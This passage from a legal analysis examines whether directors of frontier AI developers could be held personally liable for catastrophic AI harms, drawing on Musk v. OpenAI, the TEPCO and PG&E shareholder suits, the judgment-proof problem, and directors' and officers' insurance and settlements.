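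The nine jurors rejected the case on May 18, after about two hours, because Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two for a related claim of unjust enrichment. The jury found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. Musk asked for a final judgment that would let him appeal immediately. The judge had not granted it when Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reviewed the case some months later. By then she had sent the parties to mediation while their antitrust claims continued.

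In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), the law professors Murray and Andhov stress that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. No one decided whether a court should remove a chief executive or undo a restructuring either, so the outcome is weak evidence about how a judge would treat such a request in a stronger case. Verfassungsblog's *Musk v. Altman* (2026), written before the verdict, predicted that Musk would lose, partly because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already approved the restructuring.

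A shareholder with an oversight claim would have less trouble meeting the deadline to sue if the board's failure were ongoing. But charitable-trust law protects a public purpose, while the shareholder would be enforcing a duty owed to a company. OpenAI's controlling foundation is still a charity, so the state attorneys general are better placed than any shareholder to argue that a release betrays the mission.

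### A model that fails its own threshold

Suppose the developer in the earlier example is a Delaware corporation and its release is still three weeks away. The developer promised in its framework that its filter would block 99% of dangerous requests, but the filter blocks 80%. The safety committee records the result in its minutes, and the full board keeps the release date. An engineer who already owned shares when the board decided sees the minutes and hires a lawyer.

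| What she could file | What a judge would probably do |
|---|---|
| A request to block the release because it would knowingly violate SB 53 | Decline to stop it immediately, but perhaps hold a hearing before the release date |
| The same request, if no statute required the company to follow its framework | Refuse, because the decision belongs to the board |
| A request for a new reporting system | Refuse, because the minutes show that the existing system carried the warning |
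| A request for a declaration of breach | Put it on hold or dismiss it as unripe |
| A books-and-records demand | Allow a limited inspection, probably after the release |

She should put most of her effort into the first request. To get a quick hearing, she needs a plausible claim and a real possibility of irreparable harm. Her minutes would probably meet that test, though the company might accuse her of breaching her confidentiality agreement. If the minutes also showed that the company's lawyers had told the directors the release was illegal, she would have a realistic chance of an injunction; otherwise, she would probably lose.

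The company might act before the hearing. Its lawyers would urge the directors to meet, take advice, and make and record a decision. If the directors postponed the release until the filter worked, the engineer would have what she wanted, and the court could order the company to pay her lawyers for the benefit the suit had produced. If they lowered the threshold, she would lose much of her case for an injunction. If they did nothing and someone later used the model to kill people, a shareholder could show that the directors had ignored a very clear red flag, a lawsuit describing the danger.

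Her lawyer should also tell her to report the failed test to California's Attorney General, because SB 53 protects employees who do this. The Attorney General could act without proving that the directors acted in bad faith or that the company stood to lose money. The Attorney General might also be able to seek a court order against the release under the state's unfair-competition law.

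## Disasters too large for the company or the courts

Suppose nobody stops the release in the bioweapon-warning example, and the attack does $1 trillion of harm instead of $10 billion. Even if the developer were liable for only a tenth of that, it would owe $100 billion and might go bankrupt long before a shareholder could finish suing its directors. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it owes more than its assets and insurance can cover, which can happen even to a very rich company if the harm is large enough.

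### Why more harm adds no further threat

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because victims cannot collect the rest, and would treat an accident ten times as bad the same way.

Shavell built a model of how much a possible injurer spends on safety. Let x be the cost of a precaution, p(x) the chance of an accident after the injurer has taken it, H the harm, and A the most the injurer can pay. The best precaution for society makes this sum as small as possible:

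**x + p(x)H**

If A is smaller than H, an injurer who must pay for every accident and cares only about average cost minimizes **x + p(x)A** instead. H no longer appears in the sum, so a worse disaster does not change how much precaution the injurer takes.

Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion and a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing $0.8 billion would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The table shows average costs, including the cost of the safeguard.

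| Who bears the cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $20 billion | $10.8 billion |
| A developer that must pay for every accident | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| A developer that must pay only if it was careless | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |

Society would gain a lot from the safeguard, but a developer that must pay for every accident saves money by leaving it out. The last row describes a negligence rule, under which a careful company owes nothing even if an accident happens. The safeguard then removes all of the developer's expected liability instead of half, so the developer gains by buying it. Shavell shows that a negligence rule can lead injurers to take proper care even if they could not pay for all the harm. The rule still fails if they have too little to lose, which here means less than $40 billion.

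Like a negligence rule, the oversight duty imposes no liability on directors who meet its standard, so even directors of modest means have a reason to meet it. But the standard requires only a good-faith effort to monitor the danger and respond to warnings, which a board can often make without buying safeguards.

Directors also become judgment-proof at a much smaller loss than their company does. If a board's members and their insurers could pay $500 million between them, their exposure would stop growing once the company's loss reached $500 million. The $3.1 billion loss in the earlier example is about six times that, but a large developer could survive it. Shavell suggests making other people liable when an injurer cannot pay, provided that they can control the injurer and have assets of their own at stake, but directors meet only the first condition.

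His other remedies include safety regulation, criminal penalties and a minimum level of assets for anyone who wants to do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that asset requirements may undesirably keep out some companies. A rule that only companies with at least $100 billion in assets could train frontier models would limit the work to a few very large companies, and even they could not pay for $1 trillion of harm.

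### Why a trillion-dollar valuation would not pay the victims

A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth. To turn that value into cash for victims, the company would have to sell assets, borrow or issue new shares, and a disaster makes all three harder. Suppose a developer has a market value of $1 trillion and $60 billion in cash. After the attack, governments ban its main model and its shares fall by 90%. Few investors would buy new shares, because their money would go to the victims. The company might have little more than its $60 billion, and lawyers, suppliers and lenders would also want some of it.

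Compensating victims would be particularly hard for a specialist AI developer, because its most valuable asset might be the model that caused the disaster. Anthropic raised about $79 billion before fees when it listed in November 2026, but it has also committed to spend more than $250 billion on cloud services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If it failed, those companies might compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

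Shares can stay low for many years after a disaster. The Japanese state took shares in Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, after the 2011 disaster there, and hoped to sell them at a profit of 4 trillion yen to help pay for the cleanup. That plan requires an average sale price of 1,500 yen a share. The average price in fiscal 2025 was 614.9 yen, and selling at that price would bring in a profit of about 1.05 trillion yen, according to an official audit described in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

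### The suit against Tokyo Electric Power's executives

A lawsuit by TEPCO's shareholders has come closest to testing whether directors must pay for neglecting an unlikely catastrophe. In 2002, a Japanese government research body estimated about a 20% chance of a large tsunami earthquake within 30 years along a wide stretch of the Pacific coast, including the sea off Fukushima. A TEPCO subsidiary later used that assessment to calculate that a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi plant could reach 15.7 meters. Management noted that experts disagreed about the assessment, asked an academic society to study the question and took no protective measures, according to *【論説】東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a statement by Japan's Green party (緑の党グリーンズジャパン), which supports the shareholders.

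On March 11, 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami of up to about 15 meters into the plant. Three reactors melted down.

That November, shareholders asked TEPCO's statutory auditors to sue the directors. The auditors did not, so the shareholders filed the suit themselves in March 2012. As in Delaware, any recovery would go to the company. Fortune (2022) reports that they sought 22 trillion yen from five former executives. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay about 13.3 trillion yen, then worth $97 billion, and found the fifth not responsible.

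*News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear group CNIC, breaks down the court's order. About 1.6 trillion yen was for decommissioning the plant and 4.6 trillion for decontamination and other measures, which leaves about 7.1 trillion for compensating victims. So the court treated what TEPCO owed to outsiders as a loss that its directors had to repay, as an oversight claim would after an AI disaster.

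Nobody could have expected four retired executives to pay the full amount. If each had paid 1 billion yen, together they would have covered 0.03% of the order. An order a thousandth of the size would have ruined them just as surely.

On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court canceled the order. It also rejected the shareholders' appeal, in which they had raised their claim to 23.4 trillion yen, according to the judgment (裁判所, the Japanese courts' website). The shareholders had argued that the executives could have prevented the disaster by listening to the research and, for example, putting an emergency power source on higher ground, while the executives had answered that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible (Taipei Times, 2025).

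The High Court agreed with the executives that they could not have foreseen the tsunami. The dispute centered on the 2002 assessment, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the judges did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. But the Green party's statement quotes the judges as accepting that a nuclear accident could lead to the collapse of the country, and that executives with the power to order precautions should bear a heavy social responsibility.

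The shareholders said they would appeal to Japan's Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) still listed the reversal as the latest step in their suit in March 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

Criminal law, one of Shavell's remedies for defendants who cannot pay, did not punish the executives either. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel twice voted to prosecute three executives, including the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata. The trial court acquitted all three in 2019 because it doubted that the 2002 assessment was objectively reliable. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025.

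TEPCO itself has had no such defense, because Japan's nuclear compensation law makes the company liable even if it was not careless. A company can therefore owe trillions of yen for a disaster even when its directors owe nothing. In September 2026, a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay 103 more evacuees and other plaintiffs about 90 million yen in all, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*.

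### What directors have to foresee

The TEPCO ruling is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hold directors of AI companies liable. The executives had a calculation for their own plant that came close to the height of the actual wave, but this was not enough for the shareholders to win, because the calculation relied on a government forecast that experts disputed. Similarly, a developer's biologists might test a model and find that it could help a novice make a pathogen, while outside experts argue that such tests are weak evidence of what a novice could do in a real laboratory. The board could commission another study and keep selling the model while it waited, much as TEPCO kept its reactors running.

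A court that asks whether a prediction was reliable can easily neglect the harm that would follow if it were right. A 20% chance of an earthquake over 30 years is about 0.7% a year. If only one in ten of those earthquakes would have flooded the plant, and each flood would have cost TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, the expected cost would still have been about 10 billion yen a year, enough to justify spending a good deal on protection. American courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution against the expected loss in negligence cases. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

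A Delaware shareholder could not win merely by showing that a precaution was worth its price, because an oversight claim requires bad faith, whereas the Japanese case was about carelessness. On TEPCO's facts, the shareholder would have to show that the executives asked for the academic study in order to avoid acting. Emails revealing that motive would make a strong case, and so might several years of delay after the experts had agreed. Without such evidence, a Delaware court might have dismissed the suit that TEPCO's shareholders won in 2022.

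An AI company's directors would be in a weaker position than TEPCO's if the company's own safety framework already required a safeguard after a certain test result. They could not easily claim that they were waiting for experts to agree on what the result meant.

### PG&E and the victims who inherited the claim

Equipment belonging to PG&E, a California utility, started several deadly wildfires in 2017 and 2018. The worst, the Camp Fire, killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and agreed to settlements worth about $25.5 billion. Of this, $13.5 billion went to a trust for people who had lost relatives, homes or businesses, and most of the rest went to insurers that had already paid fire claims. Half of the trust's money was to come in PG&E stock, so the victims' compensation depended partly on the company's recovery.

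Under the bankruptcy plan, PG&E also gave the trust its claims against former directors and officers over the fires. Through the trust, the victims now controlled an oversight claim that they could not have brought while PG&E was solvent. The trust sued in 2021 and settled the next year for $117 million, less than 0.5% of the $25.5 billion. The company's liability insurers paid the settlement.

The $117 million settlement repaid little of the loss, and it meant that no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. Still, it was a large recovery for a suit of this kind, and it went to people who had been hurt instead of to the company's shareholders. If a frontier developer failed after a pathogen attack, families with unpaid judgments would normally rank ahead of shareholders in the bankruptcy, so they would have a better chance of receiving some of the directors' money than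 if the company survived.

### Who can sue after a company has failed

Bankruptcy also removes some of the obstacles to an oversight claim. Teligent, a drug company, went through bankruptcy after problems complying with FDA rules. The bankruptcy plan created an administrator to look after what remained of the company, and this administrator, rather than a shareholder, brought an oversight suit as the company's successor against its former directors and officers. In September 2025, the Delaware Court of Chancery let much of the suit go ahead, according to Bonadurer (2026), in *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*.

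Because the company itself was now suing, the administrator did not have to show, as a shareholder would, that asking the board to sue would have been futile. The administrator only had to show that it was reasonably conceivable that the directors were liable, which is much easier. An administrator can also usually search the failed company's emails, which shareholders have rarely been able to do since the 2025 limits on inspections.

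The complaint alleged that for a long time Teligent had no board committee responsible for FDA compliance and no rule requiring managers to tell the board about problems. The directors pointed to occasional reports from managers, but the judge thought these inadequate because the managers had decided whether and when to report. The same problem could arise at a frontier developer whose framework sends test results to an internal council and lets the council decide what to tell the directors.

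The judge dismissed the claim that the board had ignored warnings. The directors had received FDA warning letters and inspection findings, but the complaint suggested that nobody had fully explained how serious they were. Bonadurer points out that evidence that a reporting system was very bad makes it harder to prove that the directors understood the warnings. In the bioweapon-warning example, an administrator's main argument would depend on what the board had been told. If the head of testing told the board plainly that the model could help someone make a weapon, the directors understood the danger. If the board saw only a line about "elevated biology scores", the stronger claim would be that it had no proper way to learn what the scores meant.

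The court also let claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer proceed, but not those against the chief financial officer, who was not responsible for FDA compliance. An administrator might therefore have a stronger claim against an AI developer's head of research than against its finance chief. The ruling shows that an oversight claim can continue after the company is gone, but it does not increase the amount the defendants can pay.

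### Liability caps and government rescues

Governments sometimes spare a company from paying the full cost of a disaster. Ten days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the US Congress passed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance coverage and set up a public fund for victims. The fund paid about $7 billion, and people who accepted its money generally gave up their right to sue the airlines.

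Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents in advance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps it at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues think frontier developers could accept strict safety standards in return for a similar cap, though they acknowledge that a cap does not reduce the danger.

A cap on liability would also shrink the oversight claim. Suppose an AI disaster does $1 trillion of harm and a new law limits the developer's liability to $5 billion, all of it insured. The directors' failure would then cost the company only fines, lost business and perhaps higher premiums. A shareholder could sue for those losses, but the claim would leave out nearly all of the harm, however badly the directors had behaved.

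Japan kept TEPCO's liability unlimited but rescued the company. By March 2026, TEPCO had paid about 11.7 trillion yen in compensation, of which the state had supplied 11.5 trillion. All Japanese nuclear operators help repay the state through a yearly levy. According to the audit reported by 日本時事新聞, the state will recover its money by 2050 if everything goes to plan, but not until 2065 if TEPCO's share price and its own extra levy stay at their 2025 levels.

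A government rescue preserves the company and its oversight claim, and gives the government a say in what happens to that claim. A government that took over a failing AI developer might replace the board and have the company sue the old directors, with full access to its internal records. It might instead want those directors' help in controlling a dangerous model and agree not to sue them. Congress could also end such claims by statute, within the constitutional limits on taking property.

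### When no court is left

A civilization-scale event could remove the people and institutions that an oversight claim needs, including the plaintiff and the judge. This would go beyond the two ways of escaping liability that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*: the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, and the judgment-proof defendant, who cannot pay.

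The directors could still have acted in bad faith. If they ignored a clear warning on October 1, they breached their duty that day, whatever happened later. The claim first fails when a shareholder has to show that the harm to outsiders caused the company a loss. If families cannot win judgments and agencies cannot impose fines, the company never owes anything for the deaths, so the shareholder has no such loss to recover from the directors.

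The company would have a loss of its own, because its customers, offices and data centers might be gone. In theory, a shareholder could still sue over the destroyed business, but they would have to be alive, still own the shares and have a court to go to. Even if they won, there would be little to collect, because bank balances, share certificates and insurance policies have value only while other people keep their promises.

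Loss of control over an AI system could defeat the claim in a different way. People might survive and courts might stay open, but a system that controlled communications, money or the police could prevent anyone from enforcing a judgment. The families might win a ruling against the directors and still collect nothing.

The claim is more likely to survive a less complete disaster. If a pandemic stopped hearings for a year, judges could extend the deadlines and hear the suits once the courts reopened. Even if Delaware's courts were destroyed, the claim might survive, because judges elsewhere can apply Delaware law. Once the institutions recovered, though, a shareholder or bankruptcy administrator would face much the same problem as PG&E's victims did, because the defendants could pay only a tiny part of a valid claim.

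## Insurance, indemnification and who pays

Insurers paid PG&E's fire victims $117 million over the conduct of the company's former directors and officers. Insurers seem to pay in most large oversight cases. Delaware law stops a company from paying what its directors owe in an oversight suit, but lets it buy insurance that covers them. The directors' own money is normally at risk only if that insurance is missing, is too small or excludes the claim.

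### Why the company cannot pay

Companies routinely promise to indemnify their directors, which means repaying what a lawsuit costs them. If the families in the bioweapon-warning example sued a director personally, the developer could usually repay the legal fees and the settlement, as long as the director had acted in good faith.

In an oversight suit, the company collects any settlement or judgment. If the directors settled for $100 million and the company then repaid them, it would gain nothing from the settlement and would probably have paid the lawyers on both sides. Section 145(b) of Delaware's corporation statute therefore lets a company repay a director's expenses in a derivative suit, mainly legal fees, but not the settlement or judgment.

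A company can indemnify directors even for legal fees only if they acted in good faith. Deeken (2024) notes in *Blue Bell Meltdown Serves Up a Double Dip of Danger for Directors* that this makes indemnification difficult for directors whom a court has found disloyal, because that finding usually means they acted in bad faith. The company can pay directors' lawyers during the case, but the directors must promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to indemnification. Directors who win are entitled to have the company cover their legal expenses.

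The same statute lets a company buy insurance for its directors "against any liability", and Delaware Litigation notes that the Delaware Supreme Court has read this to include liabilities the company could not indemnify. An insurer's payment leaves the company better off, whereas with indemnification the company would be paying itself. Over many years, though, insurers have to collect enough in premiums to cover what they pay out, so shareholders as a group fund most of their own recoveries and also pay the insurers' and lawyers' costs.

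In 2022, Delaware's legislators allowed companies to insure directors through a captive, an insurer that the company owns. A frontier AI developer that could not find outside cover might use one, but any payout would come from the developer's own corporate group. The statute requires captive policies to exclude deliberate fraud, deliberate crime and knowing violations of law once a final judgment has established them.

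### How the cover is built

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance usually has three parts:

| Part | Whom it pays | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Side A | Directors and officers | Costs that the company cannot or will not repay, including derivative settlements |
| Side B | The company | Money it has spent indemnifying directors and officers |
| Side C | The company | Its own liability, usually only for claims that it misled investors |

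Few insurers want to risk hundreds of millions of dollars on one company, so a broker stacks policies from several insurers into a tower. The insurer at the bottom pays up to its limit, and then the next one pays. All three parts often share the same tower. Many companies add a top layer for Side A only, so that the company and its creditors cannot use it up. This layer often has fewer exclusions, and it may pay if an insurer lower in the tower wrongly refuses to.

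Suppose the developer has a shared insurance tower of $250 million and another $100 million reserved for individuals. After the pathogen attack, its investors sue because the company had exaggerated its safeguards, and that case uses up $200 million of the shared tower. That leaves the directors $150 million for the oversight suit, less than 5% of the company's $3.1 billion loss. Their lawyers' fees usually come out of the same $150 million.

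D&O policies generally cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the misconduct happened. An oversight suit might arrive two years after the attack, when insurers have raised their prices or refused to renew. Many policies also cover a later suit if the company notified the insurer of the likely claim before the policy expired, so the developer should contact its broker soon after an attack.

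### Proven deliberate wrongdoing

D&O policies exclude deliberate fraud and crime, and often willful violations of law. A plaintiff who proves that directors consciously disregarded their oversight duty might therefore eliminate the insurance coverage that would pay the judgment.

Coverage depends heavily on the exact wording of the exclusion. A director who ignored a warning has not necessarily committed fraud or broken a statute, so a judgment for ignoring it might still be insured. A judgment that the board knowingly violated SB 53 would fit the exclusion much better. Deeken warns that some policies also exclude disloyalty or bad faith, which could leave directors with no cover for an oversight judgment.

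Insurers can usually rely on these exclusions only after a final court decision against the director. In a 2008 dispute, one of AT&T's insurers refused to pay after the company settled a suit about misleading statements for $100 million in the middle of a trial. Morris James' *A Settlement Is A Settlement, Not An Adjudication Of Fraud* reports that the settlement did not count as a finding of fraud.

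In a later case, Delaware courts upheld insurance cover even though the directors had already lost at trial. In 2015, a Delaware judge found that David Murdock, who controlled the fruit company Dole, and his fellow director Michael Carter had cheated other shareholders when Murdock bought the company. Mondaq's *Litigation Developments and Mega Settlements* says the judge called their conduct "intentional and in bad faith" and held them liable for $148 million. They settled before the ruling became a final judgment. A Delaware trial court upheld cover for the fraud claim in 2018, according to Morris James, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2021. Directors who lose an oversight trial might therefore keep their insurance if they settle before final judgment.

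Dole's insurers wanted the court to apply California law, which forbids insurance for an insured person's willful acts. The court applied Delaware law because Dole was incorporated there, although it was based in California. Anthropic and OpenAI are also Delaware corporations based in California. Their directors would want a Delaware court to decide any dispute with their insurers, since a California court might apply California law.

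The exclusion gives shareholders a strong reason to settle. Suppose the directors have $150 million of insurance and $40 million of their own that a court could reach, and the shareholder has a 30% chance of winning at trial. If a win would end the insurance coverage, a trial would bring the company $12 million on average, so a $60 million settlement would be far better. An insurer might prefer a trial, but it would have to pay for the defense and could owe more if it unreasonably refused to settle or if the exclusion turned out not to apply.

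Insurance similarly influences suits over misleading investors. For *How the Merits Matter*, Baker interviewed lawyers, insurers, mediators and others, and found that the amount and structure of directors' and officers' (D&O) cover affected settlement amounts independently of how strong the cases were.

### Bodily injury

D&O policies usually exclude bodily injury, because companies buy general liability insurance for that. The oversight suit in the example seeks to recover money the developer lost because people died. If the policy excludes only claims *for* bodily injury, it should still cover the suit. If it excludes any claim *arising out of* bodily injury, the insurer has a good argument for refusing to pay.

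Fehling and Coffey (2023), in *Insurance Insights From 5th Circ. Blue Bell Coverage Ruling*, advise companies that might have to recall a product to negotiate narrower wording and exceptions for shareholder suits when they buy the policy. This advice applies even more strongly to frontier developers, because mass death is central to the catastrophic risks that SB 53 describes.

General liability insurance may not fill the gap. Blue Bell's directors sought coverage for the shareholder's suit under the company's general liability policies and lost in a federal appeals court. Elrod (2023), in *Discover Property & Casualty Insurance Company v. Blue Bell Creameries USA*, agreed that the directors were insured, because the suit concerned how they ran the company. But the policies covered only accidents, and the shareholder had accused the directors of knowingly disregarding contamination. Under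 Texas law, an intentional act is not an accident if its results could reasonably be anticipated, even if nobody wanted them.

The directors also argued that Blue Bell's losses could be traced to its customers' illnesses and deaths. Adams and Reese's *Ask Not for Whom the Blue Bell Tolls* explains that the court rejected this because the shareholder was seeking to recover Blue Bell's economic loss. So a shareholder's suit could be connected closely enough to bodily injury to fall outside the directors' D&O policy, but not closely enough to be covered by the general policy.

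Another common exclusion applies when one insured party sues another, to stop a company and its directors from arranging a lawsuit at the insurer's expense. Policies normally exempt derivative suits, and often suits by bankruptcy trustees. But the exclusion could still apply if a new board sued the old one directly, as the Long-Term Benefit Trust might want Anthropic's board to do after a disaster.

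### The new AI exclusions

Insurers worry about "silent AI", meaning AI losses that fall under policies written without AI in mind. The D&O Diary gives the example of a June 2026 suit in which a shareholder alleges that 14 Microsoft directors and officers let the company train AI models on copyrighted works. D&O insurance would not normally cover copyright infringement, but it may cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing it. A pathogen attack involving AI could similarly lead to a claim under a D&O policy.

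In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and some other policies. It would exclude claims connected with almost any use or development of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

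An absolute AI exclusion would make a D&O policy almost worthless to a company that sells only AI models, so an insurer that wanted the business would have to accept some AI risk or exclude only particular disasters. The exclusion is more dangerous for directors of a diversified group, who might not notice that a new clause had removed their cover for one division.

Insurers cannot yet impose such terms easily. The D&O Diary describes the 2026 market as soft, meaning insurers are competing hard for customers, so a buyer who dislikes an exclusion can go elsewhere. It predicts that insurers will have more power to restrict cover when competition weakens. A serious AI disaster could weaken competition very quickly.

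### What AI developers have bought

No frontier developer appears to have published the limits of its D&O insurance. American companies rarely disclose these limits, partly because plaintiffs' lawyers could use them to decide how much to ask for.

More is known about insurance for the businesses themselves. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although another of its sources said the amount was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle large claims. OpenAI's cover was not insurance for directors, and even $300 million would be only 3% of the harm in the $10 billion example.

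Tesla disclosed in 2020 that it had not renewed its directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance because the premiums were too high, and that Elon Musk had instead agreed to provide similar cover for a year from his own money. If an AI developer's founder did this, the directors would depend on the founder to protect them from claims that they had failed to supervise the founder's company.

### What large settlements have paid

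The table lists large settlements of claims that directors or officers had failed in their oversight. Some of the cases included other claims too.

| Company and subject | Settlement | Alleged loss | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, fake customer accounts (2019) | $240 million | Fines and other costs, including $185 million in penalties in 2016 | Insurers |
| Boeing, 737 MAX crashes (2021) | $237.5 million | Costs of the crashes and grounding, about $20 billion | Insurers |
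| Meta, Cambridge Analytica (2025) | $190 million | $7 billion to $8 billion, including a $5 billion fine | Unconfirmed |
| McKesson, opioids (2020) | $175 million | A $150 million penalty and the cost of other opioid suits | Insurers |
| Walmart, opioids (2024) | $123 million | Costs including a $3.1 billion settlement | Unconfirmed |
| PG&E, wildfires (2022) | $117 million | Fire settlements of about $25.5 billion | Insurers |
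| Cencora, opioids (2025) | $111 million | Opioid settlements of more than $6 billion | Unconfirmed |

Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) says many companies' insurers have funded settlements of oversight claims, so insurers may well have paid in the unconfirmed cases too. A headline that directors "agreed to pay" is therefore poor evidence that any of them paid with their own money.

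In the Boeing, Meta, Walmart, PG&E and Cencora cases, the settlement was about 0.5% to 4% of the loss. Even a strong claim would settle for little if the insurance was small, so the low percentages alone do not show how weak the claims were. McKesson's settlement was larger than the federal penalty that had prompted the suit, though by then the company was facing much bigger opioid claims. The company receives what is left of a settlement after the plaintiffs' lawyers take their fees.

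The Meta case is the most useful comparison for an AI developer, because the alleged failure concerned a technology company's treatment of the public. Shareholders said Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had ignored warnings about Cambridge Analytica and then used the company's money to protect themselves by paying the $5 billion fine. The parties settled in July 2025, one day into an eight-day trial. The settlement spared Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel from testifying, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law*, 2025).

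The law professor Jill Fisch told Bloomberg Law that such a late settlement was probably closer than usual to what the parties thought they could prove, since the lawyers had already done all the work. The Court of Chancery had approved it by April 8, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). The $190 million is about 2.4% of the $8 billion claim and equals what Meta earns in a little over a day.

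### The Blue Bell trial

Blue Bell's directors had no D&O cover to fund a settlement, and their case went through a full trial. Fehling and Coffey suggest possible reasons for the attempt to use the general liability policies: Blue Bell may have had no D&O policy, the policy may not have applied, or other claims may have used it up. The general policies would have been a poor substitute, since one had a limit of $5 million per occurrence, according to Elrod, and the shareholder's complaint put the damage at hundreds of millions at least. The complaint also asked the court to cancel the directors' and officers' stock in the company.

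Unusually, a committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the claims and decided that the company should pursue them itself. In 2024, Blue Bell handed the case back to the estate of Jack Marchand, the shareholder who had brought it and had since died. Blue Bell then argued that a $60 million settlement of a related suit in 2020 had already ended the claims. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected this argument in December 2025, partly because the company had not raised it for more than five years (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025)).

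The trial began on February 24, 2026. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that leaders regularly reviewed safety and sanitation reports from the plants, and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). But two days later, the vice president of operations testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that Kruse had stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026).

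This evidence could hurt Kruse without proving much against the outside directors, unless they also knew about the test results. Cook pressed the company's leaders on what they knew about the danger, when they learned of it and what they did. He seemed especially interested in the US Army's complaints about sanitation at the plants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026). A frontier developer's directors would face similar questions if an important customer had complained about a model's safeguards before an attack.

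The court heard the final evidence in late March 2026, with expert testimony scheduled for that week, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026). Cook does not appear to have issued a judgment by early December 2026. If he rules for the directors, Blue Bell will have to pay their legal expenses. If he finds that they acted in bad faith, the company cannot pay their damages, and they may have to pay themselves.

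No shareholder has ever won an oversight case at trial, so a judgment against directors over AI risk would be the first. The law professor Ann Lipton told Bloomberg Government that liability would probably reflect "a storm-of-the-century scenario". A judgment would still worry directors at other companies, though they might respond by buying more insurance as well as paying more attention to safety.

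### How often directors pay out of their own pockets

In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner tried to count the cases from 1980 onward in which outside directors (those who are not executives) of American public companies had paid with their own money. They searched for court decisions and reported settlements, and asked lawyers and insurance specialists about cases they might have missed. They found 13 cases in about 25 years, although shareholders had filed thousands of suits in that time.

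Enron and WorldCom are the best known of the 13. Ten former Enron directors paid $13 million of a $168 million settlement, and twelve former WorldCom directors paid about $25 million. Both companies had gone bankrupt after enormous frauds, and the investors' losses far exceeded the insurance. The lead plaintiff in the WorldCom case also insisted on principle that the directors pay something personally.

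The three professors concluded that the main risks of a lawsuit for outside directors are lost time, stress and damage to their reputation. They also found that directors' savings are most at risk when the company is insolvent, the insurance is too small and the plaintiff has a strong case. An AI disaster could easily produce all three conditions at once. The count of 13 is therefore good evidence about ordinary corporate scandals, but weaker evidence about a disaster that bankrupts a frontier developer.

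The study could also have missed secret payments, and it did not count executives. At a frontier developer, the founders may be much richer than the outside directors and much more involved in the decision to release a model, so plaintiffs would have more reason to demand money from the founders.

A later study by François Brochet and Suraj Srinivasan examined investor suits over fraud from 1996 to 2010 and found that about 11% of independent directors were defendants. According to The D&O Diary, suits that named more independent directors were less likely to be dismissed, and they settled faster and for more money. Shareholders cast more votes against directors who had been sued, and those directors were more likely to leave the board. Brochet and Srinivasan suspected that plaintiffs sometimes named directors just to increase the settlement, so larger settlements do not show that those directors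 had behaved worse.

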